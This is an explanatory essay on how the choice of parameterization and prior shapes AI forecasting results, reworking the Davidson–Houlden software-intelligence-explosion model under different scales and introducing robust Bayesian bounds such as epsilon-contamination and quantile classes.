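# Reporting how AI forecasting models depend on the choice of scale and prior

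## Why the choice of scale can change a forecast

Researchers often build quantitative models to forecast when advanced AI will arrive and what will happen afterwards. A timeline model forecasts when AI will reach a stated level of capability. A takeoff model forecasts how fast AI will improve once it does much of AI research itself. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) does both. It produces a date for the "Automated Coder", an AI that can do all the coding work of a company building advanced AI, and then a path from there to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

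AI forecasting models need numbers that nobody can measure well, such as how quickly new research ideas become harder to find. The forecasters at AI Futures Project say that data support only some of the values in their model and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Modellers usually show their uncertainty about a guess by giving a probability distribution instead of a single number. But they must choose a scale for the distribution, and that choice can change the forecast a lot even when their knowledge stays the same.

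### From guesses to a headline probability

In a 2026 update, AI Futures Project described a very small timeline model that illustrates the mechanics. Its three inputs all concern "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. One forecaster's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives, and five months for "uplift minus one" to double. Uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, so the Automated Coder arrives in roughly 21 months.

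The figure "21 months" doesn't show how uncertain its inputs are. A Monte Carlo model shows this by running the calculation many times with different inputs. A technical report by SKB, the Swedish nuclear-waste company, describes the steps: choose the inputs that nobody knows precisely, write down a probability distribution for each, draw values at random from those distributions, and compute the output. The spread of the outputs is then the stated uncertainty. JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), an official guide for measurement scientists, calls this the propagation of distributions, and the method works for any number of inputs.

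Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes 10,000 runs of a takeoff model by the researcher Tom Davidson, each with randomly drawn inputs. The results page, *Monte Carlo analysis*, gives an 89% probability of full economic automation before 2100, which means that AI took over all the work before 2100 in about 89% of the runs. The same page describes the input distributions as Davidson's beliefs, which is a fair description of the inputs to any model of this kind.

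Statisticians call such a distribution a prior, meaning the probability distribution that someone gives to an uncertain quantity before taking particular evidence into account. Rathmanner and Hutter, in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), point out that observations eventually outweigh the prior, provided it ruled nothing out, but that the prior can matter a great deal in the short term. A forecaster guessing at the behaviour of AI systems that do not exist yet is clearly in that short-term position.

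Before writing down a prior, the modeller has to choose a parameterization, which is the quantity and scale used to express the input. For example, a doubling time of five months is the same as 2.4 doublings a year, and the modeller could also use the logarithm of either number. These options are interchangeable for a single known value, but the choice matters when the value is unknown and the modeller wants to spread probability over a range.

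### A quantity between 1 and 100

Suppose we know only that a quantity lies between 1 and 100. What is the probability that it is below 10?

The obvious approach is a uniform distribution, which gives equal probability to intervals of equal length. The interval from 1 to 10 is 9 units long and the whole range is 99 units long, so the probability of a value in that interval is 9/99, or about 9%.

On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the range from 1 to 100 becomes 0 to 2, and 10 falls at 1, halfway along. Spreading probability evenly over this scale gives a 50% chance that the quantity is below 10. This is a log-uniform distribution, which gives equal probability to ranges whose endpoints have the same ratio, so a value between 1 and 10 is as likely as one between 10 and 100.

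A forecaster could also spread the probability evenly over the quantity's reciprocal, which is the scale used when converting a doubling time to a growth rate. The reciprocal runs from 0.01 to 1, a range of 0.99. The original quantity is below 10 when its reciprocal is above 0.1, which covers 0.90 of that range, so the probability that the quantity is below 10 is about 91%.

| Probability spread evenly over | Chance of being below 10 | Median | Middle 90% of the distribution |
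|---|---|---|---|
| The quantity itself | 9% | 50.5 | 6 to 95 |
| Its logarithm | 50% | 10 | 1.3 to 79 |
| Its reciprocal | 91% | 2 | 1.1 to 17 |

The range is the same in every row, and so is the professed ignorance. The medians still differ by a factor of 25.

The same effect appears in the three-input timeline model. Suppose someone accepts the model's uplift figures but knows only that the doubling time is between 2 and 12 months (a range invented for illustration). The Automated Coder then arrives within two years if the doubling time is below about 5.65 months. A uniform distribution over the doubling time gives a 36% chance of that. The same range expressed as a growth rate is 1 to 6 doublings a year, and a uniform distribution over the growth rate gives 78%. A log-uniform distribution gives 58%. A newspaper could therefore report arrival within two years as "unlikely" or "probable"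 based on the same model and the same stated knowledge.

### Converting a prior is different from flattening it again

Converting a quantity to different units or taking its logarithm does not change the facts or the probability of any outcome. The forecast can change when a modeller chooses a prior that is uniform on the logarithmic scale instead of the original scale, because the two priors assign different probabilities to the same outcomes.

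Anyone can convert a distribution from one scale to another without changing a single answer. If *p* is the density (the probability per unit) of a quantity *x*, and *y* is the same quantity on a new scale, then the density *q* of *y* is

*q*(*y*) = *p*(*x*) · |d*x*/d*y*|

This is the change-of-variables formula. The last factor is the number of units of *x* that one unit of *y* covers at that point, and it corrects for the stretching and squeezing of the scale. In the example, the uniform density is 1/99 everywhere. On the log scale, *x* = 10^*y*, so one unit of *y* covers 10^*y* · ln 10 units of *x*, and the converted density is 10^*y* · ln 10 / 99. This density rises a hundredfold from one end of the log scale to the other. The probability that *y* is below 1 is (10 − 1)/99, the same 9% as before.

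To get 50%, the modeller has to discard the converted density and declare a new one that is flat in *y*. On the original scale, this new prior has density 1/(*x* · ln 100), which is a hundred times greater at 1 than at 100. So it is a different belief about the world, with much more weight on small values. The modeller could describe either converting the density or replacing it as "we put the input on a log scale", and a reader who sees only that phrase cannot tell whether the belief changed.

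Rathmanner and Hutter compare two ways to set a prior on the square root of a fraction θ between 0 and 1. Putting a flat prior directly on the square root gives a density of 1 everywhere. Converting a flat prior on θ gives a density that rises in proportion to the square root. A rule of always choosing a flat prior therefore yields a different prior for each parameterization. *On Bayesian Data Analysis* (2010) gives an example with probabilities, where a flat prior becomes a humped curve, the logistic density, when converted to log-odds.

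### Flat on which scale?

A flat prior is based on the principle of indifference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), someone who knows of no reason to favour one of several alternatives should give each the same probability. For example, someone who knows only that a prize is behind one of three doors should give each door a probability of one third.

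When the possibilities form a finite list, renaming them doesn't change the probabilities that the principle of indifference assigns, but changing which ones are listed can. In 2026, one of the forecasters at AI Futures Project adjusted the model's takeoff results by capping the length of each simulated takeoff at two years, five years, ten years or infinity, with equal chances. Adding a one-year cap to that list would lower the probability of each other cap from 25% to 20%. A continuous quantity has no such list, so "equal" has no meaning until the modeller chooses a scale of indifference, which is the scale on which they spread probability evenly for lack of a reason to do otherwise.

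There are decent arguments for choosing one scale over another. If a modeller does not know even the order of magnitude of a quantity, it seems reasonable to treat a value between 1 and 2 as being as likely as one between 10 and 20. *Bayesian Inference in Processing Experimental Data* shows that indifference to multiplying the quantity by a constant requires a density proportional to 1/*x*, which is flat in the logarithm. This log-uniform prior has another advantage for growth models. Taking a reciprocal only flips the sign of the logarithm, so a prior that is flat in log doubling time is also flat in log growth rate. That is why the log-uniform prior in the timeline example gave the same answer, 58%, for both doubling time and growth rate.

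Using a log scale solves the problem for reciprocals and powers, but not for much else. For example, the figures that AI Futures Project discusses for today's coding uplift run from 1.04, which one forecaster treats as roughly a lower bound, to 4, the average answer in an Anthropic staff survey. If those are the ends of the range, a prior that is log-uniform in uplift gives a 49% chance that the true uplift is below 2. A prior that is log-uniform in "uplift minus one", the quantity whose doubling the model tracks, gives 75%. Both priors are "on a log scale", and they differ only in whether one is subtracted first. Neither is the forecasters' own distribution. The physics paper *Analysis of multichannel measurements of rare processes with uncertain expected background* (2013) states the general result that no prior stays the same under every possible transformation.

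Statisticians have rules that give equivalent priors under any parameterization. The best known produces the Jeffreys prior, which it derives from a statistical model of how the data depend on the unknown quantity. An input based on someone's intuition usually has no such model, so the rule is of little help where it is most needed in timeline and takeoff models.

### What the interval leaves out

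A modeller uses a probability distribution to express uncertainty about an input's value. The modeller may also be unsure which distribution to use, including how wide it should be, what shape it should have, and on which scale it should be flat. An ordinary Monte Carlo interval reflects only the uncertainty about the value, because the simulation keeps the distributions fixed.

More runs will not fix this. With 10,000 draws from the uniform distribution on 1 to 100, the estimate of the 9% probability will usually be within about 0.6 of a percentage point of the exact figure, but that precision has no bearing on whether the answer should have been 50%. The intervals in the table have the same weakness. A reader who saw only the interval for the reciprocal, 1.1 to 17, could not tell from it that another flat prior on the same range has its median at 50.5.

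Modellers sometimes acknowledge that their models understate uncertainty. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a takeoff analysis by Davidson and Houlden, concerns self-sustaining acceleration through better software on a fixed stock of hardware. One input is how far software efficiency can improve before it hits a ceiling, which was estimated from interviewees' guesses. In the comments under the article, one of the pair accepted that the uncertainty about this input is far bigger than their Monte Carlo analysis allowed for. At AI Futures Project, one forecaster thought the 2026 model's 70% probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and cut it to 60% by hand, partly because of unknown unknowns, for which the model had no distribution.

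A forecaster can also include doubt about the distribution in the model by drawing a scale at random, then drawing a value on that scale. With a one-third chance for each scale in the 1-to-100 example, the answer is 50%. This is coherent, and someone who needs one number for a decision may have to do it. But the one-third chances are themselves a prior that somebody chose, and a reader who sees only the 50% can't tell that the answers on the separate scales ranged from 9% to 91%.

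Modellers can show how a forecast depends on the choice of scale and prior by rerunning the model with the same ranges but with probability spread evenly on other scales, and reporting the answers side by side. They can also compute the lowest and highest answers that a class of priors allows, which statisticians call robust Bayesian analysis. Many also draw sensitivity charts, such as tornado charts or charts of Sobol indices, which show how much of the variation in the output comes from each input. These charts take the input ranges or distributions as given, so they do not show how the answer depends on the prior, but they can suggest which inputs' priors to vary first.

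## Rerunning a model on other scales: the Forethought takeoff model

Rerunning a model on other scales is the most direct way to show how much its forecast depends on the choice of scale. Davidson and Houlden published their takeoff model in August 2025 with Forethought, a research organisation, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. It is a good model to rerun because it has only four uncertain inputs and a reader can check part of the result by hand.

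### How the model works

The simulation begins when an AI company deploys what Davidson and Houlden call ASARA. This is AI that can replace every human researcher at the company with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human. From then on, AI does all the research on AI software, while computing power stays constant. Better software has the same effect as adding AI researchers, who then improve the software further.

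Davidson and Houlden describe this loop with a law of motion from growth economics:

d*S*/d*t* = *a* · *R*^*λ* · *S*^(1 − *β*)

Here *S* is the level of software, *R* is research input and *a* is a constant. Research input combines cognitive labour *L* and experimental computing power *C* as *R* = (*bL*)^*α* · (*cC*)^(1 − *α*), where *b* and *c* are constants. Because AI does the research, *L* is proportional to *S*.

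The exponent *λ* reflects the losses from working in parallel. If *λ* is below 1, doubling the research input less than doubles the pace of progress. The exponent *α* is the weight of labour relative to experiments. The exponent *β* measures how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better.

With *C* constant, the growth rate of software is proportional to *S*^(*λα* − *β*). So each time software doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(*λα* − *β*), and the time needed for the next doubling changes by a factor of 2^(*β* − *λα*). Davidson and Houlden rewrite this with two quantities that are easier to estimate, *p* = *λα* and *r* = *λα*/*β*:

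next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1))

*p* is the number of times the pace of progress doubles if the amount of parallel labour suddenly doubles. *r*, the returns to software research, is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of software takes less time than the one before. With *p* at 0.3, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last if *r* is 1.2, 14% less if *r* is 3.6, and 37% more if *r* is 0.4.

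If *r* stayed above 1 forever, software would become infinitely good in a finite time. Davidson and Houlden prevent this with a ceiling on how good software can get. They subtract the same amount from *r* after every doubling, so that *r* reaches zero at the ceiling. Acceleration therefore always stops before the ceiling, when *r* falls to 1, and the starting value of *r* determines how close to the ceiling that happens. An *r* that starts at 1.2 falls to 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling, and one that starts at 3.6 does so after 72% of them.

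### The four inputs

The Monte Carlo simulation draws these inputs independently:

| Input | Low | Median | High | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 | Log-uniform |
| Returns to software research, *r* | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | Log-uniform |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 | Uniform |
| Returns to parallel labour, *p* | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Log-uniform |

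At least three years of AI progress happen within one year in 57% of the runs, and at least ten years do in 18%. For progress within four months, the figures are 41% and 12%. A "year of progress" means a year at the recent pace of AI overall. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that pace to software, so three years of AI progress require six years' worth of software progress.

Davidson and Houlden start their estimate of *r* from a value of about 1.4 for computer vision. They double it to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable AI, and raise it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. They then lower it to 3 because computing power for experiments no longer grows, and to 1.7 because researchers can no longer pick the easy improvements that each new scale of hardware makes available. They subtract another 0.5 because they expect returns to have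 worsened by 2030. This gives a median of 1.2, and they set the bounds at one third and three times the median.

The starting figure also depends on a prior. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains that for computer vision and three other fields, the researchers had only an average growth rate of software efficiency, so they updated a "fairly uninformative prior" on a single data point. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) show that their version of the law of motion has three unknown parameters, so determining them takes at least four observations of efficiency, even without noise. With fewer observations, the estimates have to rely on prior assumptions.

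Chess offers much better data, because the developers of the program Stockfish test each change and record the gain. Epoch AI estimates an *r* of 0.83 for chess, with a standard error of 0.15, which is slightly below the threshold of 1 but doesn't rule out a value above it. The median estimates for the four data-poor fields are all above 1, though not by a statistically significant margin. Later estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, also fall on both sides of 1. The prior matters a lot because the data don't settle whether *r* is above 1, which is the most important question about it.

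There is even less evidence for the other inputs. For the initial speed-up, Davidson and Houlden compare several methods, including surveys of researchers and a simple economic model. Most give figures between 10 and 28, but Davidson and Houlden deliberately choose a lower median of 8. They know of no good evidence for *λ*, which is one of the two factors in *p*. They base the range for the ceiling on a comparison between AI training and human learning, and on guesses about how far learning could improve beyond the human brain.

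### The chance that *r* is above 1 on three scales

Davidson and Houlden state that software progress will "probably (~60%)" accelerate after the initial speed-up. That figure is the probability that *r* starts above 1, so we can see how it depends on the scale without rerunning the simulation. The calculations below use their published ranges but do not appear in their paper.

On a log scale, the range from 0.4 to 3.6 has length ln 9, and the part above 1 has length ln 3.6, or 58% of the total, which matches their statement. If the distribution is instead uniform over *r*, the part above 1 is 2.6 units out of 3.2, or 81%. If it is uniform over 1/*r*, which runs from about 0.28 to 2.5, the part with *r* above 1 is only 33%.

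So the same range is compatible with saying that progress will very probably accelerate, or that it probably won't.

Nobody reports research returns as 1/*r*, but it is a reasonable scale to use because it appears in the model's own equation. The exponent in the doubling-time rule is *p*(1/*r* − 1), so equal steps in 1/*r* change the exponent by equal amounts, while equal steps in *r* do not. For example, moving *r* from 0.4 to 0.8 changes the exponent six times as much as moving it from 1.2 to 1.6.

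The inverse, 1/*r*, is the number of times research input has to double for software to double once. An economist who wanted to know how much input is needed for progress would find this number more natural than *r*.

The definition of *r* gives another reason. Since *r* = *p*/*β*, 1/*r* is proportional to *β*, the parameter for ideas getting harder to find, when *p* is fixed. If *p* is 0.3, the range for *r* corresponds to a *β* between about 0.083 and 0.75. A modeller who started from the law of motion, fixed *p*, and put a uniform prior on *β* over that range would get 33% without considering 1/*r*.

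This doesn't make 33% the right answer. The log scale is probably the best of the three for this input. Davidson and Houlden reach their median mostly by multiplying uncertain factors, and an error in one factor changes the result by a ratio. It therefore makes sense to treat "three times too high" and "three times too low" as equally likely. The log scale doesn't fit perfectly, though, because their last adjustment is a subtraction and because a product of several independent uncertain factors tends to cluster near the middle of a log scale rather than spread evenly across it.

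The choice of scale matters in a similar way for the initial speed-up. If *r* stayed at 1, software would have to improve six times as fast as it did recently to fit three years of AI progress into one. The log-uniform distribution from 2 to 32 gives a 60% chance of a speed-up above 6, and a uniform distribution over the same range gives 87%. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, so their range corresponds to an initial doubling time of about three days to six weeks. A uniform distribution over that doubling time would lower the chance to 29%.

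A uniform prior on *r* or on the speed-up favours fast progress, while a uniform prior on the reciprocal of either favours slow progress. A modeller who used the same kind of scale for both would therefore push the results in the same direction twice. The 57% and 18% would presumably rise with the first kind of prior and fall with the second, but finding out by how much requires running the full simulation.

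The ceiling is the only input with a uniform distribution, and it is uniform over years of progress, from six to sixteen. The training compute behind AI systems, adjusted for better software, has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this range corresponds to an improvement by a factor of 10^6 to 10^16. The distribution is therefore log-uniform over the factor. A uniform distribution over the factor itself would be a poor choice, because it would put 90% of the probability above 10^15.

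Even so, a log-uniform distribution over the number of years is also reasonable. Davidson and Houlden treat a ceiling more than ten years away as one of the conditions for squeezing ten years of progress into one. Their distribution gives this a 60% chance, and the log-uniform one gives 48%. This difference is much smaller than the one for *r*, mainly because the range is proportionally narrower. The top of the range is less than three times the bottom (16 versus 6), whereas for *r* it is nine times the bottom (3.6 versus 0.4).

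### Keeping the median at 1.2

One objection to comparing 81%, 58% and 33% is that Davidson and Houlden did not rely on the range alone. They also argued for a median of 1.2. A uniform distribution over *r* has a median of 2.0, and a uniform distribution over 1/*r* has a median of 0.72, so anyone who accepts their argument for 1.2 should reject both.

A fairer test keeps the median at 1.2. It puts half of the probability between 0.4 and 1.2 and half between 1.2 and 3.6, so the scale affects only the spread within each half. The table compares the two approaches, again using new calculations from the published range. It also includes the chance that *r* is above 2.4, the high value that Davidson and Houlden use when they plot example simulations.

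| Probability spread evenly over | *r* above 1, range only | *r* above 1, median kept at 1.2 | *r* above 2.4, range only | *r* above 2.4, median kept at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* | 81% | 62.5% | 37.5% | 25% |
| log *r* | 58% | 58% | 18% | 18% |
| 1/*r* | 33% | 55% | 6% | 12.5% |

The log-uniform row doesn't change, because 1.2 is already the midpoint of the range on a log scale.

Keeping the median of *r* at 1.2 on all three scales removes most of the disagreement about whether *r* is above 1. The three answers now span 7.5 percentage points instead of 48. Half the probability lies above 1.2 on every scale, so the answers differ only in the probability between 1 and 1.2, which is small because the two values are close. It is 12.5% on the scale of *r*, 8% on the log scale and 5% on the scale of 1/*r*.

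Fixing the median has less effect on the upper tail. The chance that *r* is above 2.4 is still twice as high on one scale as on another. The median determines how much probability lies above 1.2, but not how much of it is just above 1.2 and how much is near 3.6. A modeller making a claim about *r* above 2.4 needs a second piece of evidence, such as a reason to believe in a particular 90th percentile.

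This matters for the more dramatic forecast, an 18% chance of ten years of progress in one year. That figure matches the 18% chance of an *r* above 2.4 by coincidence, but the two are related, since a higher *r* keeps progress accelerating for longer. When one reader in a forum discussion of the model set *r* to 3.6 and left everything else unchanged, the chance rose to about 60%. The 18% forecast is therefore probably more sensitive to the choice of scale than the 57% figure, even for someone who fully accepts the median.

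It is a lot to ask readers to accept the median. Davidson and Houlden estimated *r* at 1.7 before their final subtraction. A log-uniform distribution with that median, and bounds again at a third and three times the median, gives a 74% chance that *r* is above 1. Skipping that subtraction raises the probability by 16 percentage points, about twice the difference that the scale makes once the median is fixed. For questions near the centre of the distribution, a forecaster's time is better spent defending the median than debating the scale.

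The bounds are also questionable. All of these distributions assign zero probability to an *r* above 3.6. Three scales cover only a few of the priors someone could hold, so the bounds over a whole class of priors can be wider.

### What the paper discloses

The arithmetic above is possible only because Davidson and Houlden state every range and distribution. They also plot the distributions for the initial speed-up, *r* and the ceiling, and show example simulations with low, middle and high values of each. They have published their code and an online tool where readers can enter their own inputs. They call the model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation", warn that uncertainty about the inputs carries through to the results, and advise readers to take at most one significant figure seriously.

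They also report two variants of the model. One accounts for the time it takes to train each new generation of AI, which must shrink as progress accelerates. This hardly changes the results: the variant gives a 57% chance of three years of progress in one year and a 19% chance of ten, compared with 56% and 17% in the baseline runs reported alongside it.

In the other variant, AI speeds up research gradually over five years instead of all at once. Davidson and Houlden start this simulation earlier, when software has more room to improve, so they raise the range for *r* to between 0.57 and 5.1 and move the ceiling three years further away. The chance of three years of progress in one year rises only from 56% to 59%, but the chance of ten years nearly doubles, from 17% to 32%, which they attribute to the more aggressive inputs. They present both variants as evidence that the main conclusion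 is robust, and "probably" still fits the three-year result and "somewhat unlikely" the ten-year one, but the near doubling might leave a reader who cares about the ten-year outcome less reassured.

Neither variant tests the choice of scale, because *r* has a log-uniform distribution throughout. The paper comes closest to this question in a short appendix, "Objection to our sampling procedure". The objection is that *r* and *p* are not the fundamental quantities, and that perhaps the simulation should draw *λα* and *β* instead, since those appear in the law of motion. Because *β* = *p*/*r*, drawing *p* and *r* independently means that a high *p* implies a high *β*, and it isn't obvious why the two should be connected.

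Davidson and Houlden answer that the connection reflects what they know. Their best evidence compares how fast software has improved with how fast research input has grown, and the ratio of those growth rates is an estimate of *r*. If the evidence showed that *r* was 2, anyone who then came to believe in a higher *p* would also have to believe in a higher *β* to stay consistent with it. This is a good argument about which quantities to draw independently, but it doesn't address the scale on which to spread each one's probability. Someone could agree that the evidence is about *r* and still wonder whether to use a distribution that is flat in *r*, log *r* or 1/*r*.

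They add that they don't expect a more sophisticated procedure to change the results much, and that far more of the uncertainty comes from the values of the inputs. The appendix contains no rerun to back this up. A small calculation suggests that switching from *r* to *β* does make little difference, as long as the modeller stays on a log scale. Suppose the simulation draws *p* as before but draws *β* independently from a log-uniform distribution between 0.083 and 0.75. The chance that *r* is above 1 is still 58%, and the chance that it is above 2.4 rises from 18% to 20%. About 8% of the draws have an *r* above 3.6, which Davidson and Houlden had excluded, so their worry about ignoring the evidence on *r* has some basis. But if *β* has a uniform distribution over the same range, the chance that *r* is above 1 drops to 36%.

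### The objection that the paper understates its crudeness

When Davidson posted the paper on a forum, one reader objected that its detail and apparent rigour were out of proportion to the evidence for its inputs. Davidson and Houlden had guessed, for instance, that better data could make learning at least 3 times and plausibly 300 times more efficient. The reader asked why the upper figure wasn't 3,000 or 3 million. The reader appreciated the caveats but expected most people not to study the paper closely and to overestimate how much evidence was behind the headline forecast.

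Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code, and that the paper is long because it has to estimate the inputs. He argued that a Monte Carlo simulation adds no real complexity for someone who is already estimating ranges, and that precise equations let other people see the reasoning and change the assumptions. An earlier draft had more caveats, which reviewers found excessive, but Davidson now thought the reviewers had been wrong. He removed "exactly" from a description of the paper as forecasting how big the explosion would be. He also promised a prominent statement that guesswork and subjective judgement significantly influence the results, and the published version includes one.

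Both have a point. Dropping the simulation would not have made the guesses better, and would have made them harder to examine. But a reader can't work out from a verbal caveat how far to move a number. "Massive uncertainties" could mean that 60% could just as reasonably be 50%, or that it could just as reasonably be 30%, and a reader would have reason to react differently to each.

Davidson gave a more informative answer to another reader in the same discussion, who had found an arithmetic mistake. The paper's guesses about how far learning could improve beyond the human brain added up to as much as 14 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but the text gave 12 and the simulation used 10. Davidson corrected the text and used the online tool to rerun the model with an upper limit of 16. The chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed, but the chance of ten years of progress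 in one year rose by roughly 10 percentage points, from about 15%.

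## Bounds over a class of priors

Uniform priors on *r*, log *r* and 1/*r* are three choices among infinitely many. Every continuous prior is uniform on the scale that replaces each value with its percentile under that prior. So a modeller who accepted a uniform prior on every scale would have to accept every continuous prior on the range from 0.4 to 3.6, and the chance that *r* is above 1 could be anything from 0 to 100%. Peña and Zamar (1993), in *On Bayesian Robustness*, use a related equivalence to restate doubt about a prior as doubt about the parameterization, keeping the prior fixed and changing the quantity it applies to.

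Robust Bayesian analysis gets more useful bounds by considering only a class of priors that fit what the analyst knows. Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* (1994) defines the field broadly as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued that prior information is usually too vague for a single distribution to express.

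Ruggeri, in *Bayesian Robustness*, calls a comparison of a few priors "informal" sensitivity analysis and a search over a whole class of priors "global". If the results vary little across the class, the choice of prior within it hardly matters. If they vary widely, the analyst can collect more data or find a reason to exclude some of the priors.

### Two priors with the same median and quartiles

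Suppose an expert says that a quantity has a median of 0 and quartiles at −1 and 1, and that its distribution is symmetric with a single peak. A normal distribution with a variance of 2.19 fits this description. So does a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with much heavier tails. An analyst then measures the quantity once, with a normally distributed error of variance 1. Ruggeri takes this example from a 1985 textbook by Berger and gives the posterior mean, which is the average of the distribution after the measurement, under each prior:

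| Measurement | Posterior mean, normal prior | Posterior mean, Cauchy prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 1.37 | 1.27 |
| 4.5 | 3.09 | 4.09 |
| 10 | 6.87 | 9.80 |

The normal prior always pulls the estimate 31% of the way back towards zero. It gives a value above 10 a probability of less than one in a hundred billion, so it treats a measurement of 10 as largely error. The Cauchy prior gives such a value a probability of about 3% and keeps the estimate close to the measurement.

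Both priors fit the expert's statements equally well, so the statements can't show which estimate is right. Similarly, if a forecaster gives only a median and quartiles for some feature of AI progress, and progress turns out far faster than expected, those three numbers don't determine how much the forecaster should change their mind.

### Contaminating a prior

One way to define a class is to start from a single prior and allow for some error in it. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, study the epsilon-contamination class, which contains every prior of the form

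*π* = (1 − *ε*)*π*₀ + *εq*

Here *π*₀ is the base prior, *q* is the "contamination", and *ε* is how much error the analyst thinks the base prior could have. Berger and Berliner consider letting *q* be any distribution, any symmetric distribution with one peak, or any distribution that leaves the mixture *π* with one peak.

The bounds are easy to derive when *q* can be anything. Suppose the base prior gives an event probability *p*. The mixture gives it (1 − *ε*)*p* plus *ε* times whatever probability *q* gives it. That second probability is 0 if *q* lies wholly outside the event and 1 if *q* lies wholly inside it, so

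(1 − *ε*)*p* ≤ P(event) ≤ (1 − *ε*)*p* + *ε*

The width of this range is always *ε*. Davidson and Houlden's log-uniform prior gives a 58% chance that *r* is above 1, and contaminating it by 10% gives a range of 52% to 62%. A contamination of about 14% would bring the lower bound down to 50%.

Allowing 10% contamination doesn't cover disagreement about the scale. Every prior in this class has at least 90% of the base prior's density at every point, but the uniform prior on *r* has only 27% of the log-uniform density at *r* = 0.4, and the uniform prior on 1/*r* has only 27% at *r* = 3.6. Including either one would require 73% contamination, which would widen the bounds to 16% and 89%. The range of 52% to 62% therefore suits a modeller who trusts the log scale and worries about small errors in the distribution, while someone who seriously considers another scale needs a different class.

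### The bounds after seeing data

The calculation changes once there are data, because Bayes' rule gives more weight to values that make the observed data more probable. The likelihood of a value is the probability of the observed data if that value is the true one. Under the base prior, let *m* be the average likelihood and *p*\* the event's posterior probability. Let *L*ᵢₙ be the highest likelihood of any value inside the event and *L*ₒᵤₜ the highest outside it.

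The contamination raises the event's probability most if *q* puts all its weight on the best-fitting value inside the event. It lowers the probability most if *q* puts all its weight on the best-fitting value outside. The bounds are therefore

highest = [(1 − *ε*)*mp*\* + *εL*ᵢₙ] / [(1 − *ε*)*m* + *εL*ᵢₙ]

lowest = (1 − *ε*)*mp*\* / [(1 − *ε*)*m* + *εL*ₒᵤₜ]

If every value predicts the data equally well, these bounds are the same as the bounds before the data. According to *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval for Priors* (Sivaganesan, 1993), Peter Huber first studied this range for arbitrary contaminations in 1973.

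Purely for illustration, suppose that Epoch AI's chess estimate of *r*, 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, were a direct measurement of *r* for AI software with a normally distributed error. Only ratios of likelihoods matter, so we can scale the likelihood to equal 1 at *r* = 0.83. The likelihood just above *r* = 1 is then 0.53, and the average likelihood under the log-uniform prior is 0.21. The base prior gives a posterior probability of about 10% that *r* is above 1. With 10% contamination, the bounds on this probability are 6% and 29%.

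The data moved the whole range down but also more than doubled its width, from 10 percentage points to 23. The range widened because *q* can be concentrated at the value that best fits the data. A contamination concentrated at 0.83 gives the chess result almost five times the probability that the base prior gives it, so the contamination's weight grows from 10% to 34%.

Restricting the shape of the contamination can prevent much of this. *Ranges of Posterior Measures for Priors with Unimodal Contaminations* (Sivaganesan and Berger, 1989) derives posterior ranges for contaminations with a single peak. Sivaganesan's 1993 paper requires the mixture itself to have a single peak, in the same place as the base prior. One of its examples has a normal base prior with mean 0 and variance 2, a measurement error with variance 1, and 10% contamination.

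If the measurement is 1, the interval with 95% posterior probability under the base prior has a probability between 94.5% and 95.1% across the priors in the class. If the measurement is 3, the range is 86.1% to 96.3%. The prior matters more when the data are surprising, because a measurement of 3 is further out in the base prior's tail, where a small contamination has more influence.

### Fixing quantiles and requiring a single peak

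A modeller may be more confident in a few percentiles than in any complete distribution. A quantile class contains every prior that assigns specified probabilities to specified intervals, however the probability is spread within each interval. Davidson and Houlden argue mainly for a median of 1.2, so a natural choice is the class of all priors on the range 0.4 to 3.6 with that median.

Across the priors in this class, the probability that *r* is above 1 ranges from 50% to 100%. Each prior puts half its probability above 1.2 and the other half between 0.4 and 1.2. The probability that *r* is above 1 is 50% if all of that lower half lies below 1, and 100% if all of it lies above 1.

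The second of those priors is hard to take seriously. It puts half the probability on a very small part of the range and rules out every value below 1, although the modeller's own range starts at 0.4. Robust Bayesian analysis is often criticised for allowing such priors. The lecture notes *Other topics* object that most standard classes are too large and include unreasonable priors. Ruggeri goes further and lists contamination by arbitrary distributions among the "useless" classes, whose ranges are easy to compute.

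The usual reply is to add conditions that exclude the unreasonable priors, such as requiring a single peak. This condition alone narrows the bounds only slightly. If *r* has a single peak and a median of 1.2, the chance that it is above 1 can still be anywhere from 54% to 100%.

The lower bound rises because a single-peaked density that has started to fall cannot rise again. Suppose the peak is below 1. The density between 1 and 1.2 must then be at least as high as the average density between 1.2 and 3.6, which is 0.5/2.4, or about 0.21 per unit of *r*. The interval from 1 to 1.2 is 0.2 wide, so it holds at least 4% of the probability. Moving the peak above 1 puts more probability in that interval. The upper bound doesn't change, because the peak can be a spike between 1 and 1.2.

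Requiring a single peak has a much stronger effect when more percentiles are fixed. The log-uniform prior has its quartiles at 0.69 and 2.08. Fixing these as well as the median leaves a range of 50% to 75%, and requiring a single peak narrows it to 56% to 60%. The density can no longer spike between 1 and 1.2, because a quarter of the probability has to fit between 0.4 and 0.69. If the density kept rising from there until it passed 1, the interval from 0.69 to 1.2 would hold more than its required quarter.

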